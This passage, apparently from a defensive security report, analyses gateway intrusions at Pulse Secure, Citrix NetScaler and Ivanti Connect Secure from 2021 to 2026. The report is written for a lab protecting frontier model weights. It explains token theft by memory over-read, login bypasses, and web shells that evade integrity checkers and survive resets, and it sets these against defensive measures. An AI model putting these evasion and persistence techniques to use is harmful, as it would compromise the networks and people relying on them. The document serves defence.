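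Between April 17 and 20, just before Mandiant published its findings, one group went back to dozens of compromised appliances and removed its web shells. Perez and colleagues thought this unusual for Chinese espionage groups. But in at least one case, the group left the altered upgrade program behind. A search of that appliance would have found no web shells, and installing the vendor's patch would then have put one back.

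Mandiant advised owners to upgrade from the appliance's console, a direct connection for administrators, because that method doesn't run the altered program. CISA required a full factory reset of compromised appliances.

### The US government's response

On April 20, the day the zero-day became public, CISA's *ED 21-03* gave federal civilian agencies three days to find every Pulse Connect Secure appliance they used and run Ivanti's integrity checker on it. If the checker found nothing, the agency had to run it again daily or apply the workaround until a patch was available, and then install each new update within 48 hours.

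An agency that found changed files had to disconnect the appliance from the network immediately but leave it switched on, because cutting the power would erase the memory that investigators needed. It also had to ask Ivanti for help copying the memory and disk. CISA couldn't make the first copies itself because of how Ivanti had configured the software.

Before putting a compromised appliance back into service, the agency had to reset it, update it and change the password of every account that had passed through it. The order also covered any account that those accounts could modify. If one of the lab's directory administrators had logged in through a compromised gateway, the lab would probably have to change every password. The requirement was severe but hard to avoid because, as CISA warned in its advisory, an intruder with harvested passwords could return even after a factory reset and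 a full patch.

Twenty-four federal agencies used the product, according to a CISA source cited in Breaking Defense's *CISA Investigates Possible Hacks of Federal Agencies* (2021). At least five had run the integrity checker and found signs of possible unauthorized access, and CISA was still working with each agency to confirm whether it had been breached. The public figure was still "at least five" in June. It counts agencies with suspicious findings, some of which may not have been breached, and excludes the Defense Department, which the directive didn't cover.

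### How many others

An Associated Press report in June 2021, which CBS News published as *Little-noticed cyber spying campaign blamed on China was much wider than thought*, named three victims outside the federal government: Verizon, which found a compromise in one of its labs; the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California; and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority. None of the three had found evidence of stolen data, but this is only mildly reassuring because the intruders routinely deleted logs and the archives they had used to carry data out. Mandiant found signs of data theft at some other organizations.

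Some reported victims may also have been misidentified. CISA told Montgomery County, Maryland, that intruders had attacked its appliances, but the county said it had found no compromise.

Mandiant and the British defense company BAE Systems knew of dozens of compromised organizations by late May. Bloomberg's *Private Equity Debt Left a Leading VPN Open to Chinese Hackers* (2026) reported a larger figure almost five years later. Security.NL's *Bloomberg*, a Dutch summary of that investigation, puts the total at 119 organizations, including defense companies in Europe and the United States.

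Pulse Secure itself was reportedly among the victims. This Week in Security, a newsletter that also summarized the investigation, says Ivanti discovered the breach in February 2021 and that the hackers got in through Pulse Secure's own VPN product. The Dutch summary describes a back door that the hackers added to the company's VPN software. That could mean an altered appliance on Pulse Secure's own network or, much more seriously, altered software that the company shipped to customers. As of April 2021, Mandiant had found no sign that the back doors it studied came from tampering with the company's network or software distribution. Secure Blink's *Chinese hackers used VPN flaws to breach dozens of Ivanti customers* reports that Ivanti disputes that its products contained a planted back door.

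### The link to China

Mandiant divided the activity into at least two clusters. It saw UNC2630 at US defense companies between August 2020 and March 2021, and UNC2717 at government agencies around the world between October 2020 and March 2021. It listed SLOWPULSE only among UNC2630's tools. Mandiant couldn't match all the malware to either cluster and thought other groups were probably using some of the same tools.

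In April, Perez and colleagues suspected that UNC2630 worked for the Chinese government and thought it might have ties to APT5, a Chinese espionage group. Their evidence, which they called limited, was mainly similarities to intrusions in 2014 and 2015, when APT5 had altered the software of network devices and stolen military technology. An outside party that Mandiant trusted but didn't name had found evidence connecting UNC2630 directly to APT5, but Mandiant couldn't confirm the connection. Mandiant said it didn't have enough evidence to suggest that any government sponsored UNC2717.

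Five weeks later, Perez and colleagues made a firmer attribution. They now believed that the groups using the malware were affiliated with the Chinese government, and assessed that both clusters were serving that government's priorities. One reason was that APT5 had previously targeted a significant number of the compromised organizations. This is fair evidence, though more than one country spies on large defense companies.

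Another reason was that many victims worked in fields that China's 14th Five-Year Plan treats as important. This reason is much weaker, because Mandiant's list of those fields includes energy, healthcare, telecommunications, advanced manufacturing, and sports and culture, which together make up a large part of any modern economy.

Mandiant used words such as "suspect" and "assess" rather than stating a level of confidence, and some later reports were less cautious. In early May, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Mandiant had linked APT5 to the exploitation, although Mandiant had said it couldn't make that connection. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "irresponsible and ill-intentioned", according to ClearanceJobs' *CISA Calls for Emergency Actions* (2021). By June the US government had made no formal attribution. The case that China was responsible is plausible and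 rests on several kinds of evidence, but the public evidence is thinner than in the case against APT41, which led to criminal charges.

Mandiant had direct evidence that these and other Chinese groups were stealing credentials, email and intellectual property with both commercial and military uses. The weights of a frontier model would probably count as intellectual property of this kind.

### Does a hardware key help if the gateway checks it?

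When a researcher at the lab logs in with her hardware key, some machine has to check whether the key's response is valid. That machine sends the key a new random number. The key signs the number with a secret that never leaves it, and the machine verifies the signature using a public key it has on file. An intruder without the hardware key can't produce the signature, and can't reuse a recorded one because the next login will use a different number.

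All of this depends on the machine checking signatures correctly. If the gateway does the checking and an intruder has altered its code, the intruder can send a false signature, or none, and the gateway will proceed as if it had received a correct one. Mandiant didn't describe a version of SLOWPULSE for hardware keys. But the version that skipped the second login step did so without breaking a code or a token, and the same approach should work against a key.

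So the hardware key can't keep this intruder from logging in to the gateway, but it still protects the researcher's accounts on other systems that check the key themselves. If Microsoft 365 had required a key and checked it, a password stolen at the gateway would not have been enough to sign in there.

Moving the check to an identity provider on a separate server may achieve little by itself. SLOWPULSE defeated RADIUS logins even though a separate server did the checking and correctly refused the intruder, because the altered code on the gateway overwrote the refusal. The benefit of moving the check therefore depends on which machines act on the provider's answer.

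| Who checks the key | Can the intruder get a gateway session without the key? | Can the intruder open a virtual desktop without the key? |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway | Yes | Yes, if the desktop trusts the gateway |
| An identity provider, but only the gateway acts on the answer | Yes, by overwriting the answer | Yes, if the desktop trusts the gateway |
| An identity provider, and the desktop also demands its proof | Yes | Not by altering the gateway's login check |

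In the last arrangement, the provider signs a short statement that the researcher has passed the check, and the desktop verifies the provider's signature before letting her in. The gateway doesn't have the provider's signing key, so an intruder there can't forge a valid statement. If the researcher's machine also connects directly to the provider to log in, her password never reaches the gateway in readable form.

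A separate provider also keeps its own records. Perez and colleagues recommended comparing the login server's log with the gateway's, because a login that failed on one and succeeded on the other would reveal SLOWPULSE. A missing record on the server would be just as suspicious. The comparison wouldn't expose the version that only recorded passwords, since those logins were real. It could also fail if the gateway never logged the intruder's session. By May, Mandiant had found a tool called CLEANPULSE that may have prevented the gateway from recording certain events.

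The provider also needs strong protection, because an intruder who altered it could enter every system that trusts it. Keeping it away from the internet-facing edge helps, but intruders have altered login checks deep inside networks too. The security company Sygnia found that Velvet Ant, a China-linked group, had been in an organization's network for nearly a decade and had replaced the login modules on its Linux servers, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* (2026). Some of the replacements accepted a secret password, and others also recorded users' passwords.

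Even with an uncompromised provider and desktops that require its proof, an intruder on the lab's gateway could still use the gateway's directory account and look for flaws in the internal machines it connects to. iTnews' *Attackers chain three Ivanti VPN zero-days for root access* reports that in October 2026 an intruder on an Ivanti gateway used the appliance's directory account to search for administrators' passwords and captured unencrypted credentials from passing traffic. The security company Volexity judged, with low confidence, that this intruder was a criminal rather than a spy, but a spy could do the same from that position.

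The intruder could also show researchers a fake login page and collect their passwords. The hardware key does help here, because modern keys tie each signature to the address of the site that requested it, and the provider would reject a signature made for the gateway's address.

The key gives much less protection after a genuine login. If the researcher's desktop traffic passes through the gateway in readable form, the intruder can wait for her to touch her key and then watch her screen, send their own keystrokes, or steal her session token.

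## Stealing sessions after login: Citrix Bleed in 2023 and its successors

An intruder can steal session tokens from a gateway without controlling it. CVE-2023-4966, a NetScaler flaw that researchers nicknamed Citrix Bleed, let outsiders read pieces of an appliance's memory, some of which contained the tokens of staff who had already logged in. Citrix released a fix on October 10, 2023, about six weeks after the earliest known attacks. It has since fixed at least three more NetScaler flaws that expose memory.

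### A reply that runs on too long

When a web server answers a request, it writes the reply into a block of memory and then sends a certain number of characters from that block. If that number exceeds the reply's length, the server also sends whatever is stored next to the reply. Programmers call this mistake a buffer over-read. For example, if the reply is 500 characters long but the server sends 5,000, the person who made the request also gets 4,500 characters of unrelated memory.

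That memory can include live session tokens. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023) describes attacks in which the leaked memory contained a valid session cookie, the text in which a browser carries its token. The attacker needed no account. A single request might return nothing useful, but an attacker can keep sending requests, and on a busy afternoon most of the lab's 500 researchers would have live tokens on the gateway.

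Unlike a memory overflow, an over-read only copies data out. It doesn't need to change a file or leave a web shell, so an integrity checker would correctly find nothing wrong. Mandiant's *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023) reports that investigators found no logs or other traces of the theft on the appliances themselves. Some owners could search web requests recorded by separate equipment in front of the gateway. A lab without such equipment would probably never learn that anyone had taken a token.

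A stolen token gives the intruder less than a code-execution flaw would, because it provides one researcher's session, with her permissions, rather than root access to the gateway. But if that researcher can reach the weights cluster, her session may be all the intruder needs.

### Why neither the hardware key nor the patch stops it

An intruder who presents a researcher's token gains access to her session, because the gateway accepts the token in place of her password and hardware key. Kevin Beaumont called the result "point and click simple access to Remote Desktop inside orgs firewalls", according to The Record's *‘Citrix Bleed’ vulnerability targeted by nation-state and criminal hackers*.

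Citrix's patch stops the appliance from sending the extra memory, but the gateway still accepts tokens that have already leaked. Mandiant warned that hijacked sessions could continue after the update. Beaumont added, as the security company Anvilogic noted, that they also survived a restart unless an administrator ended them by hand. Changing the researcher's password alone doesn't help either, because the intruder doesn't need it.

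### From Monday to Thursday

Suppose the lab lets a session last up to seven days, so that researchers don't have to log in every morning.

On Monday at 10:00 a researcher logs in with her password and hardware key. At 14:00 an intruder exploits the over-read and finds her token in the leaked memory. The lab installs the patch on Tuesday at 20:00 and restarts the gateway, but nobody ends the existing sessions. At 03:00 on Thursday, 31 hours after the lab installed the patch, the intruder presents the token and the gateway opens the researcher's virtual desktop.

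Three measures could have changed this outcome. They differ mainly in how they deal with an intruder who uses the token on Monday afternoon instead of waiting until Thursday.

| Measure | Intruder who waits until Thursday | Intruder who starts at 14:00 on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| End all sessions right after patching | Can't get in | Loses the session on Tuesday evening, after about 30 hours |
| Limit every session to 12 hours | Can't get in | Loses the session at 22:00 on Monday, after 8 hours |
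| Bind the token to the researcher's machine | Can't get in | Can't get in |

Ending sessions is the easiest measure, since each researcher only has to log in once more, but it needs to come after the patch. If the lab ended the sessions on Tuesday afternoon and patched that evening, the intruder could steal the new tokens in between. Ending a session also doesn't undo what the intruder did with it. Mandiant saw intruders use stolen sessions before owners had patched, and warned that they could collect more credentials from inside. It therefore advised owners to consider changing the credentials of everyone who had access through a vulnerable appliance.

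A short session lifetime works even if the lab doesn't know about the flaw, which matters when attacks begin weeks before a patch. The limit has to apply to the total length of the session, because an intruder can keep a session alive by using it if the gateway only ends idle ones.

A device-bound token works only together with a secret that stays on the researcher's machine. When she logs in, her thin client creates a pair of keys, stores the private key in a security chip and gives the gateway the public key. The gateway then regularly requires a fresh signature as well as the token. An over-read could leak the token and the public key, but an intruder can't make signatures with either. The design has to use a key pair because if the gateway kept a copy of the secret, the same leak could expose it.

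Binding doesn't help if the intruder has infected the thin client or altered the gateway's code to skip the signature check, as intruders did with login checks on Pulse Secure appliances. The lab also needs a gateway and thin clients that support binding.

Tying a token to the researcher's internet address is a weaker substitute. Her address changes when she moves from home to a hotel, so a strict rule would keep logging her out. An intruder may also connect from a plausible address. The FBI's *Update on SVR Cyber Operations and Vulnerability Exploitation* (2024), a joint US and British advisory, describes hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, routing traffic through home and mobile connections to blend in with legitimate users. It recommends short token lifetimes and monitoring for reused tokens.

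### The attacks of 2023

Mandiant dates the earliest known attack to late August 2023, but discovered it only in mid-October, while investigating an intrusion for a client. Citrix said that its own staff had found the flaw, and that as of October 10 no customers or industry partners had reported any sign of an exploit to it. The two statements are consistent, and both appear in TechTarget's *Mandiant*, a news report from October 2023.

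On October 17 Mandiant warned that attackers were exploiting the flaw and that owners needed to end sessions as well as patch. An owner who installed the fix the day it was released but did nothing else could have left stolen tokens working for the whole week before the warning.

An exploit script was public by October 25, according to Tenable's *CVE-2023-4966*. By November 1, GreyNoise had counted 64 internet addresses attacking NetScaler appliances, according to Anvilogic. CISA had given federal civilian agencies three weeks to patch, until November 8. On November 2, thousands of appliances worldwide were still vulnerable, including nearly 2,000 in North America.

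Mandiant first reported victims in professional services, technology and government. It later added legal organizations, and said the victims were in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Hackread's *Mandiant Tracks Four Uncategorized Groups Exploiting Citrix Vulnerability* reports that Mandiant was tracking four clusters of intruders, none of which it had linked to a known group.

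### The best-documented victims were hit by criminals

Criminals carried out the Citrix Bleed intrusions that are best documented publicly. On November 21, CISA, the FBI, Australia's cyber security agency and a US center that supports state and local governments published a joint advisory about LockBit. LockBit was a ransomware operation that supplied its file-encrypting software to affiliates, who carried out the break-ins.

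The advisory names one victim, Boeing Distribution, the aircraft maker's parts business, which has a separate network. Boeing gave the agencies technical details of the attack, and much of the advisory draws on them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the affiliates also took data.

The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the country's largest bank, was another recent LockBit victim and may also have been breached through Citrix Bleed. Beaumont had shared a search result showing that the bank had an unpatched NetScaler, but this doesn't prove that the intruders used it. Affiliates of a second ransomware group, Medusa, also used the flaw, according to ThreatDown's *Citrix Bleed widely exploited, warn government agencies*.

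Charles Carmakal told Cybersecurity Dive that almost anyone with a vulnerable server would probably lose session tokens, which the attackers could use later. He thought the criminals were starting with the largest organizations and those they expected to pay. If so, the attackers collected tokens first and chose their victims afterward, and a delay like the one between Monday and Thursday would have been common. That delay would have given owners who acted promptly a real chance to end their sessions before the attackers used the stolen tokens.

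### What evidence there is of state use

The most direct evidence that states used Citrix Bleed is a statement by Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, who told reporters on a call the day the advisory came out that both state hackers and criminal groups were exploiting the flaw. The Record's account of the call doesn't name a country behind the state hackers or any of their victims. Goldstein's statement deserves some weight because CISA receives non-public reports from victims and other agencies, but nobody outside the government can check his claim.

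The early attacks also fit espionage. In August, before the flaw was public, somebody was using it against government and technology organizations. In October Carmakal said that Mandiant was considering espionage as a motive but didn't know who was responsible.

In a 2024 advisory, the FBI and other agencies included CVE-2023-4966 in a list of flaws that they assessed the SVR had "the capability and interest" to exploit. They described two other flaws, in Zimbra mail servers and in JetBrains' TeamCity (a tool for building software), as ones the SVR had actually exploited. The Citrix entry is therefore a prediction about the SVR, whose targets include technology companies, rather than a report that it had exploited the flaw.

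The public record probably understates espionage through this flaw by an unknown amount. Spies who use stolen sessions have good reason to stay hidden, unlike ransomware gangs, which announce themselves to their victims. The appliance also keeps no record of the theft.

### CitrixBleed 2

On June 17, 2025, Citrix published a bulletin about CVE-2025-5777. Like the 2023 flaw, CVE-2025-5777 is an over-read that can expose session tokens on appliances that handle remote logins. Beaumont called it CitrixBleed 2. F5's *CitrixBleed2 and Cisco Criticals, Action on and by Crooks, Cost of Cyberattacks* reports that Citrix said it had found no evidence that the two flaws were related, but accepted that they shared some characteristics. Whether they are related makes little difference to an appliance's owner, because the stolen tokens work the same way.

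A more important dispute is over when the attacks began, and the estimated date kept getting earlier. On June 26 Citrix had no evidence of any attacks. Soon afterward the security company ReliaQuest reported intrusions that it attributed to the flaw with medium confidence, according to Splunk's *CitrixBleed 2*. GreyNoise at first dated its earliest sighting to July 1. After applying a new detection rule to its old records, it changed the date to June 23, 11 days before exploit code became public.

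Amazon later reported even earlier attempts to use the flaw. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* says the company's decoy machines recorded them before Citrix disclosed the flaw. A spokesperson said Amazon had discovered the campaign in May, according to The Record's *‘Advanced’ hacker seen exploiting Cisco, Citrix zero-days*. That would put the first attempts more than two weeks before Citrix's bulletin.

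CISA added the flaw to its catalog on July 10 and gave federal agencies one day to fix it, compared with three weeks in 2023. The next day Citrix updated its earlier post, *NetScaler Critical Security Updates for CVE-2025-6543 and CVE-2025-5777* (Shetty, 2025), and maintained that it had had no evidence of exploitation when it announced the flaw. Amazon's findings don't disprove this, because Citrix's statement was only about what it knew at the time. But Citrix had said much the same in October 2023, after weeks of attacks. When a flaw leaves so few traces, a vendor's report that it has seen no attacks gives owners little reassurance.

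The attackers' identity is no clearer. CyberScoop reported that Amazon had high confidence that the actor using the Citrix flaw was also using an unknown flaw in Cisco's Identity Services Engine, which decides which people and devices may join a network. Amazon called the actor highly resourced because it had two zero-days and custom malware for the Cisco product. Amazon didn't attribute the campaign to a state or a criminal group, and the actor was attacking targets across the internet indiscriminately, which is unusual for a spy trying to keep an exploit secret.

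The other evidence is mixed. GreyNoise traced the first addresses it saw to China, but CISA had previously linked another address used in the attacks to the RansomHub ransomware group. Neither finding is strong evidence alone, because intruders often work through rented or hijacked machines. The reported targets, the Pennsylvania attorney general's office and the Dutch Public Prosecution Service, would both interest a foreign government, but The Record says only that the flaw was allegedly used against them. The public evidence of state involvement is therefore weaker for this flaw than for Citrix Bleed, where at least one official confirmed it.

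CitrixBleed 2 also showed that a gateway's owner can end the wrong sessions. Citrix told customers to reset their remote-desktop connections after patching. Beaumont objected that this left the login token valid, so an intruder's desktop would reconnect, according to Help Net Security's *Check for CitrixBleed 2 exploitation even if you patched quickly! (CVE-2025-5777)* (2025). If the lab had followed those instructions on Tuesday evening, its researchers would have been briefly disconnected, and the intruder could still have returned on Thursday. Mandiant's 2023 instructions had covered login sessions as well as desktop connections.

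### The leak of March 2026

Citrix disclosed another over-read, CVE-2026-3055, on March 23, 2026. Its own staff had found this one too. The flaw could expose live session tokens, but only on appliances that act as a SAML identity provider. Help Net Security's *Critical NetScaler ADC, Gateway flaw may soon be exploited (CVE-2026-3055)* (2026) reported that the security company Rapid7 thought this setup was probably very common among organizations with single sign-on. A second flaw in the same bulletin, CVE-2026-4368, was a timing error that could give one user another user's session.

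Attackers began exploiting CVE-2026-3055 within a few days. Researchers at watchTowr said their decoy machines had recorded exploitation starting on March 27, from addresses they already associated with attackers. Another research company, Defused, also saw suspicious activity that day but described it as attackers checking which appliances had the vulnerable setup. It reported actual exploitation on March 29, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*.

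The two days matter because watchTowr published its analysis of the flaw on March 28. The attacks that Defused saw closely resembled watchTowr's demonstration, so some attackers had probably copied it. But if watchTowr's own date is right, other attackers had worked out the flaw without its analysis. Neither company named a group or a country.

By then, NetScaler had introduced a feature that can block some attacks without restarting the appliance. It could shorten the wait between Monday's leak and Tuesday's repair, but the lab would still have to cancel any tokens that had already leaked. Three months later, in *CVE-2026-8451*, Underhill (2026) reported another NetScaler flaw that leaks memory in response to SAML requests.

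### CVE-2026-19490 needs no token

CVE-2026-19490, which Citrix disclosed on August 19, 2026, also lets an outsider in without a password or second factor, but it is a different kind of flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19490* (2026), the flaw's official record, lists CISA's classification of it as an authentication bypass through an alternate path, meaning that the appliance has a route on which it fails to check properly whether a visitor has logged in.

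The intruder doesn't steal anyone's token, so the attack doesn't depend on a researcher being logged in. The measures from the Monday example (ending every session, shortening session lifetimes and binding every token to a machine) wouldn't help much, because the intruder could still get around the login. Installing the patch closes that way in, but the lab would then have to check what an intruder might have changed beforehand. In these respects the flaw is closer to the login bypass that intruders used against Pulse Secure appliances in 2021 than to Citrix Bleed.

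Arghire (2026), in *Critical NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks*, dates exploitation to September 3 at the latest. The evidence is that NetScaler sensors belonging to a company called Previdian received requests matching a public exploit, sent from addresses in Australia, the United States and Germany. This is narrower evidence than the headline suggests. The security vendor GajShield pointed out that the requests were attempts and didn't prove that anyone had broken into a real organization's appliance.

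Singapore's cyber security agency warned of active exploitation on September 7, and CISA added the flaw to its catalog two days later, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Citrix security advisory (AV26-833)* (2026). The catalog entry doesn't show whether any attack succeeded, because CISA counts failed attempts on decoys as exploitation.

CVE-2026-88772, the code-execution zero-day with the same earliest known date, is a separate flaw. The August update didn't fix it, so even owners who installed that update the day it came out remained exposed until September 27.

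## Removing an intruder from the appliance: Ivanti Connect Secure from 2024 to 2026

The owner of a vulnerable gateway has to patch the flaw, look for evidence that anyone exploited it before the patch, and evict any intruder, which includes cancelling every credential, token and key the intruder may hold. An owner can do any one of these tasks properly and still fail at the others.

Between 2024 and 2026, investigators found intrusions into Ivanti Connect Secure appliances that a patch didn't end, and others that Ivanti's integrity checker didn't report. Suppose an intruder breaks into the lab's appliance, leaves a web shell and copies the password of the gateway's directory account. The lab then installs Ivanti's patch and runs the integrity checker, which reports no changed files. The intruder may still have both the web shell and the password.

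### Volexity's discovery

In the second week of December 2023, Volexity, a US company that monitors networks and investigates intrusions, noticed an intruder moving between machines on a customer's network. Volexity traced the activity to the customer's Ivanti gateway, where nothing had raised an alarm. The gateway may have been compromised as early as December 3, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Day Flaws in Ivanti* (2024).

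The intruder had combined two zero-days. CVE-2024-21887 is a command injection, in which the appliance runs text from a request as a command. Exploiting it normally requires an administrator's login, but CVE-2023-46805, an authentication bypass, removes that requirement.

Once on the appliance, the intruder added a back door to a legitimate program and installed a keylogger to record passwords. Volexity said the stolen information let the intruder move to a handful of internal systems and "ultimately gain unfettered access to systems on the network", as quoted in iTnews' *Ivanti patches two exploited zero-day bugs*. The intruder also put a web shell called GLASSTOKEN on the victim's web servers, so discarding the gateway would not have removed the intruder from the network.

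Volexity called the intruder UTA0178 and suspected a Chinese state group. Mandiant, which was working with Ivanti, called it UNC5221. Mandiant first described UNC5221 only as a suspected espionage actor, according to CTFIOT's *Cutting Edge*, a repost of Mandiant's findings, and later added the suspected link to China. Google now calls UNC5221 Armory Castle. UTA0178 and UNC5221 cover much the same activity but may not match exactly.

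### From fewer than ten victims to more than 2,100

When Ivanti disclosed the two flaws on January 10, 2024, investigators knew of fewer than 10 affected customers. Ivanti had no patch yet. It published a workaround that impaired some features and planned to release patches in stages between the week of January 22 and the week of February 19, Cybersecurity Dive reported. SecurityWeek's *Volexity Catches Chinese Hackers Exploiting Ivanti VPN Zero-Days* pointed out that customers who had installed every available update were as exposed as anyone else.

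Eight days later, Volexity had found a web shell called GIFTEDVISITOR on more than 2,100 appliances, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Unit 42 counted roughly 28,500 Ivanti gateways that month, so about one in 14 had this web shell. The share of compromised appliances was probably higher, because other intruders used other tools.

Most of these victims probably lost little beyond the gateway. Lin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Cutting Edge, Part 3*, a Mandiant report, that much of the activity was automated and that intruders followed up on a smaller number of appliances. Where they did, the damage could be severe. The victims included US defense companies and MITRE, the research organization that maintains the list of CVE numbers. In some of the intrusions that CISA investigated, the attackers gained control of the victim's whole Windows domain, the set of accounts and machines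 that one directory manages. They did this partly with remote-login and scanning tools that Ivanti ships on the appliance.

From January 19, a second suspected Chinese group, which Mandiant calls UNC5325, used another zero-day, CVE-2024-21893, to bypass the workaround. This flaw, a server-side request forgery, lets an outsider make the gateway send a request to itself. The appliance accepts the request because it appears to come from inside, so the outsider can reach the command injection again. Ivanti disclosed the flaw on January 31, with patches and a new workaround. Less than 12 hours later, a new version of another web shell, BUSHWALK, was on a victim's appliance.

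| Disclosed | Flaw | Type |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | CVE-2023-46805 | Authentication bypass |
| January 10 | CVE-2024-21887 | Command injection |
| January 31 | CVE-2024-21888 | Privilege escalation, which gives a user an administrator's rights |
| January 31 | CVE-2024-21893 | Server-side request forgery |
| February 8 | CVE-2024-22024 | Mishandled XML, which lets an outsider reach restricted resources |

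The fifth flaw affected appliances that already had the January patches, so a conscientious owner had to change the gateway three times in 29 days. An owner who had applied the workaround was unprotected for 12 of those days, despite having good reason to feel protected.

### CISA orders a disconnection and is breached itself

On January 19, CISA told federal civilian agencies to apply the workaround. On January 31, it instead ordered them to disconnect every Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure appliance by the end of Friday, February 2 (ThreatDown, *CISA: Disconnect vulnerable Ivanti products TODAY*). To reconnect an appliance, an agency had to reset it, update it and replace the certificates, keys and passwords it had held. The agency also had to treat the directory accounts connected with the appliance as compromised.

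Two days was very short notice for equipment that staff use to log in, but CISA had seen one workaround fail and had reason to doubt the tool meant to show which appliances were safe.

In March 2024 CISA confirmed that intruders had exploited Ivanti products on its own network and that it had taken two systems offline. One of them held security information about US chemical plants. CISA later dated that intrusion to January 23–26 and said the intruder had installed a web shell on an Ivanti appliance, but that it had found no evidence of stolen data.

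The organization was probably among the best informed about these flaws that week. The dates fall within the 12 days when attackers could bypass the original workaround, so the appliance may have had the workaround and still been open to attack.

### How an integrity checker works

For each software version, the vendor lists the files that should be on the appliance, with a fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. The checker recalculates the fingerprints and reports any file that isn't on the list or whose fingerprint doesn't match.

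Ivanti provides this tool in two forms. The internal checker runs on the appliance every two hours by default. An administrator loads the external one onto the appliance and runs it when needed.

The checker does catch intruders. Mandiant (2025) reported that in the winter of 2024–25, its results helped Ivanti and its customers discover attacks that exploited a new flaw. A changed program file on an appliance is strong evidence of a break-in, since owners have no ordinary reason to change one. A clean result is much less informative, because an intruder can evade the checker in several ways.

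| What the checker can miss | Example on Ivanti appliances | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made and undone between scans | Intruders activated BUSHWALK when they needed it, then restored the original file | Logs that the appliance sends to another machine as events happen |
| Files outside the checker's list | An encrypted copy of BUSHWALK sat in a folder that the checker skips | Examination of a full copy of the disk |
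| Tampering with the checker | UTA0178 altered the tool so that it showed no new or mismatched files | Examination of a disk copy on a separate, clean machine |
| Changes made only in memory | UTA0576, an intruder found in October 2026, altered running code and left the files alone | A copy of the memory, taken before a restart |

BUSHWALK used several of these gaps together. Every web request includes a line identifying the visitor's browser, and UNC5325 altered the appliance so that one particular browser name switched the web shell on and another switched it off. The first name made the appliance decrypt the hidden web shell, put it in place of a legitimate program and add that program to the list of files the checker ignores. The second made it put the original program back, correct its date and remove the entry from the list, leaving the encrypted copy on the disk for later use. Lin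 and colleagues noted that an intruder who did this quickly, between two scans, could keep the risk of detection low.

CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024) reported that investigators had found web shells on appliances where both forms of the checker showed no mismatched files. The intruders had overwritten files, changed their dates and returned the appliances to what looked like a clean state. Agencies from five countries signed the report, which warned that a scan could give owners "a false sense of security".

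A vendor can close some of these gaps by scanning more often and having the checker skip fewer folders. Tampering is harder to prevent as long as the checker runs on the machine it is checking, because an intruder with root access can alter the checker too.

### Does a factory reset remove everything?

A factory reset replaces the appliance's software with an original copy that the appliance keeps on a separate part of its disk. The reset removes anything the intruder put in the running software. It doesn't help if the intruder has also altered the original copy.

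CISA concluded from laboratory testing that an intruder might be able to keep root access to an Ivanti appliance through upgrades and factory resets. CISA and its partner agencies advised owners to assume that a sophisticated intruder could keep access after a reset and stay dormant for any length of time. They urged owners to weigh this risk when deciding whether to keep using the product.

Ivanti objected that an intruder who tried CISA's technique remotely would lose the connection to the appliance, and said that neither it nor its partners knew of any intruder who had kept access after the recommended updates and reset. It also released a new version of the external checker to help detect such attempts.

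Lin and colleagues described LITTLELAMB.WOOLTEA, a back door that UNC5325 had installed on some appliances and that was designed to survive upgrades and factory resets. It added itself to a backup that the appliance restores after an upgrade. It also tried to open the original copy of the software and alter the program that carries out a factory reset.

The malware failed to survive a reset because it used the wrong encryption key. Each version of Ivanti's software encrypts its part of the disk with a different key, and the malware tried to open the original copy with the key of the version then running. The two keys differ on any appliance that has been updated at least once. Mandiant and Ivanti examined one such appliance after a reset and found no trace of the malware.

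This supports Ivanti's claim about what had happened so far, but the protection is weak. The malware failed because its developers hadn't allowed for the second key, and they could try to fix that mistake. On an appliance that nobody had ever updated, the keys would have matched. CISA was also describing what an intruder could do, while Ivanti was describing what investigators had seen. Investigators may miss some successful attempts when intruders delete logs and evade the checker.

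CISA's assumption is the better one to plan on for a lab that expects states to want its weights. CISA and its partners advised buyers to choose products they can restore from trusted media, meaning a clean copy of the software from outside the appliance. They thought returning the device to the manufacturer was the only reliable remedy when an intruder can alter the tool that verifies the software.

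### Two flaws and a dormant back door in 2025

On January 8, 2025, Ivanti disclosed CVE-2025-0282, a memory overflow that lets an outsider run code without logging in. Mandiant found that attackers had been exploiting it since mid-December and linked the activity to Chinese espionage. According to the security company Deepwatch, the intruders tampered with logs and blocked genuine upgrades. An administrator who tried to install the fix could therefore have left the appliance running its old software.

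Some of these appliances contained a back door that CISA named RESURGE. The agency first described it in March 2025 and published a fuller analysis almost a year later, which the Russian magazine Хакер covered in *На устройствах Ivanti нашли «спящую» малварь RESURGE* (2026).

The RESURGE back door waits for the intruder to connect to it. Most back doors instead contact a server that the intruder controls, and a network monitor may notice that connection. RESURGE checks each incoming encrypted connection before it reaches the web server, looking for a particular pattern in the opening message. Ordinary visitors still reach the real login page. When the pattern matches, RESURGE sends back a forged Ivanti certificate, which shows the intruder that they have reached the back door. CISA noted that this certificate crosses the network unencrypted, so a defender who records traffic in front of the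 gateway can search for it.

RESURGE sends nothing out until the intruder connects to it, so it could stay on an appliance for months without producing any suspicious traffic. It survives restarts and can create accounts and reset passwords. CISA also found a companion program that decrypts, alters and re-encrypts images of the firmware that starts the machine. CISA had warned about this kind of persistence in 2024, although Хакер's account doesn't establish whether it survives a full factory reset.

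The second flaw of 2025, CVE-2025-22457, was a memory overflow that accepted only a narrow range of characters, and at first it seemed to allow nothing worse than a crash. Ivanti fixed it on February 11, and the fix drew little attention. In mid-March UNC5221 began using the flaw to run code on appliances that didn't have the update. Mandiant thought the group had probably studied the patch and found a complicated way to exploit the flaw, according to a copy of Mandiant's report in GCVE, a vulnerability database.

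The same thing happened with Citrix's CVE-2026-8452 in the summer of 2026. Owners who promptly install every update, including those with mild descriptions, avoid this kind of attack. Owners who waited until the danger was public would have had to look for an intruder as well as install the update.

### October 2026: an intruder who left nothing to find

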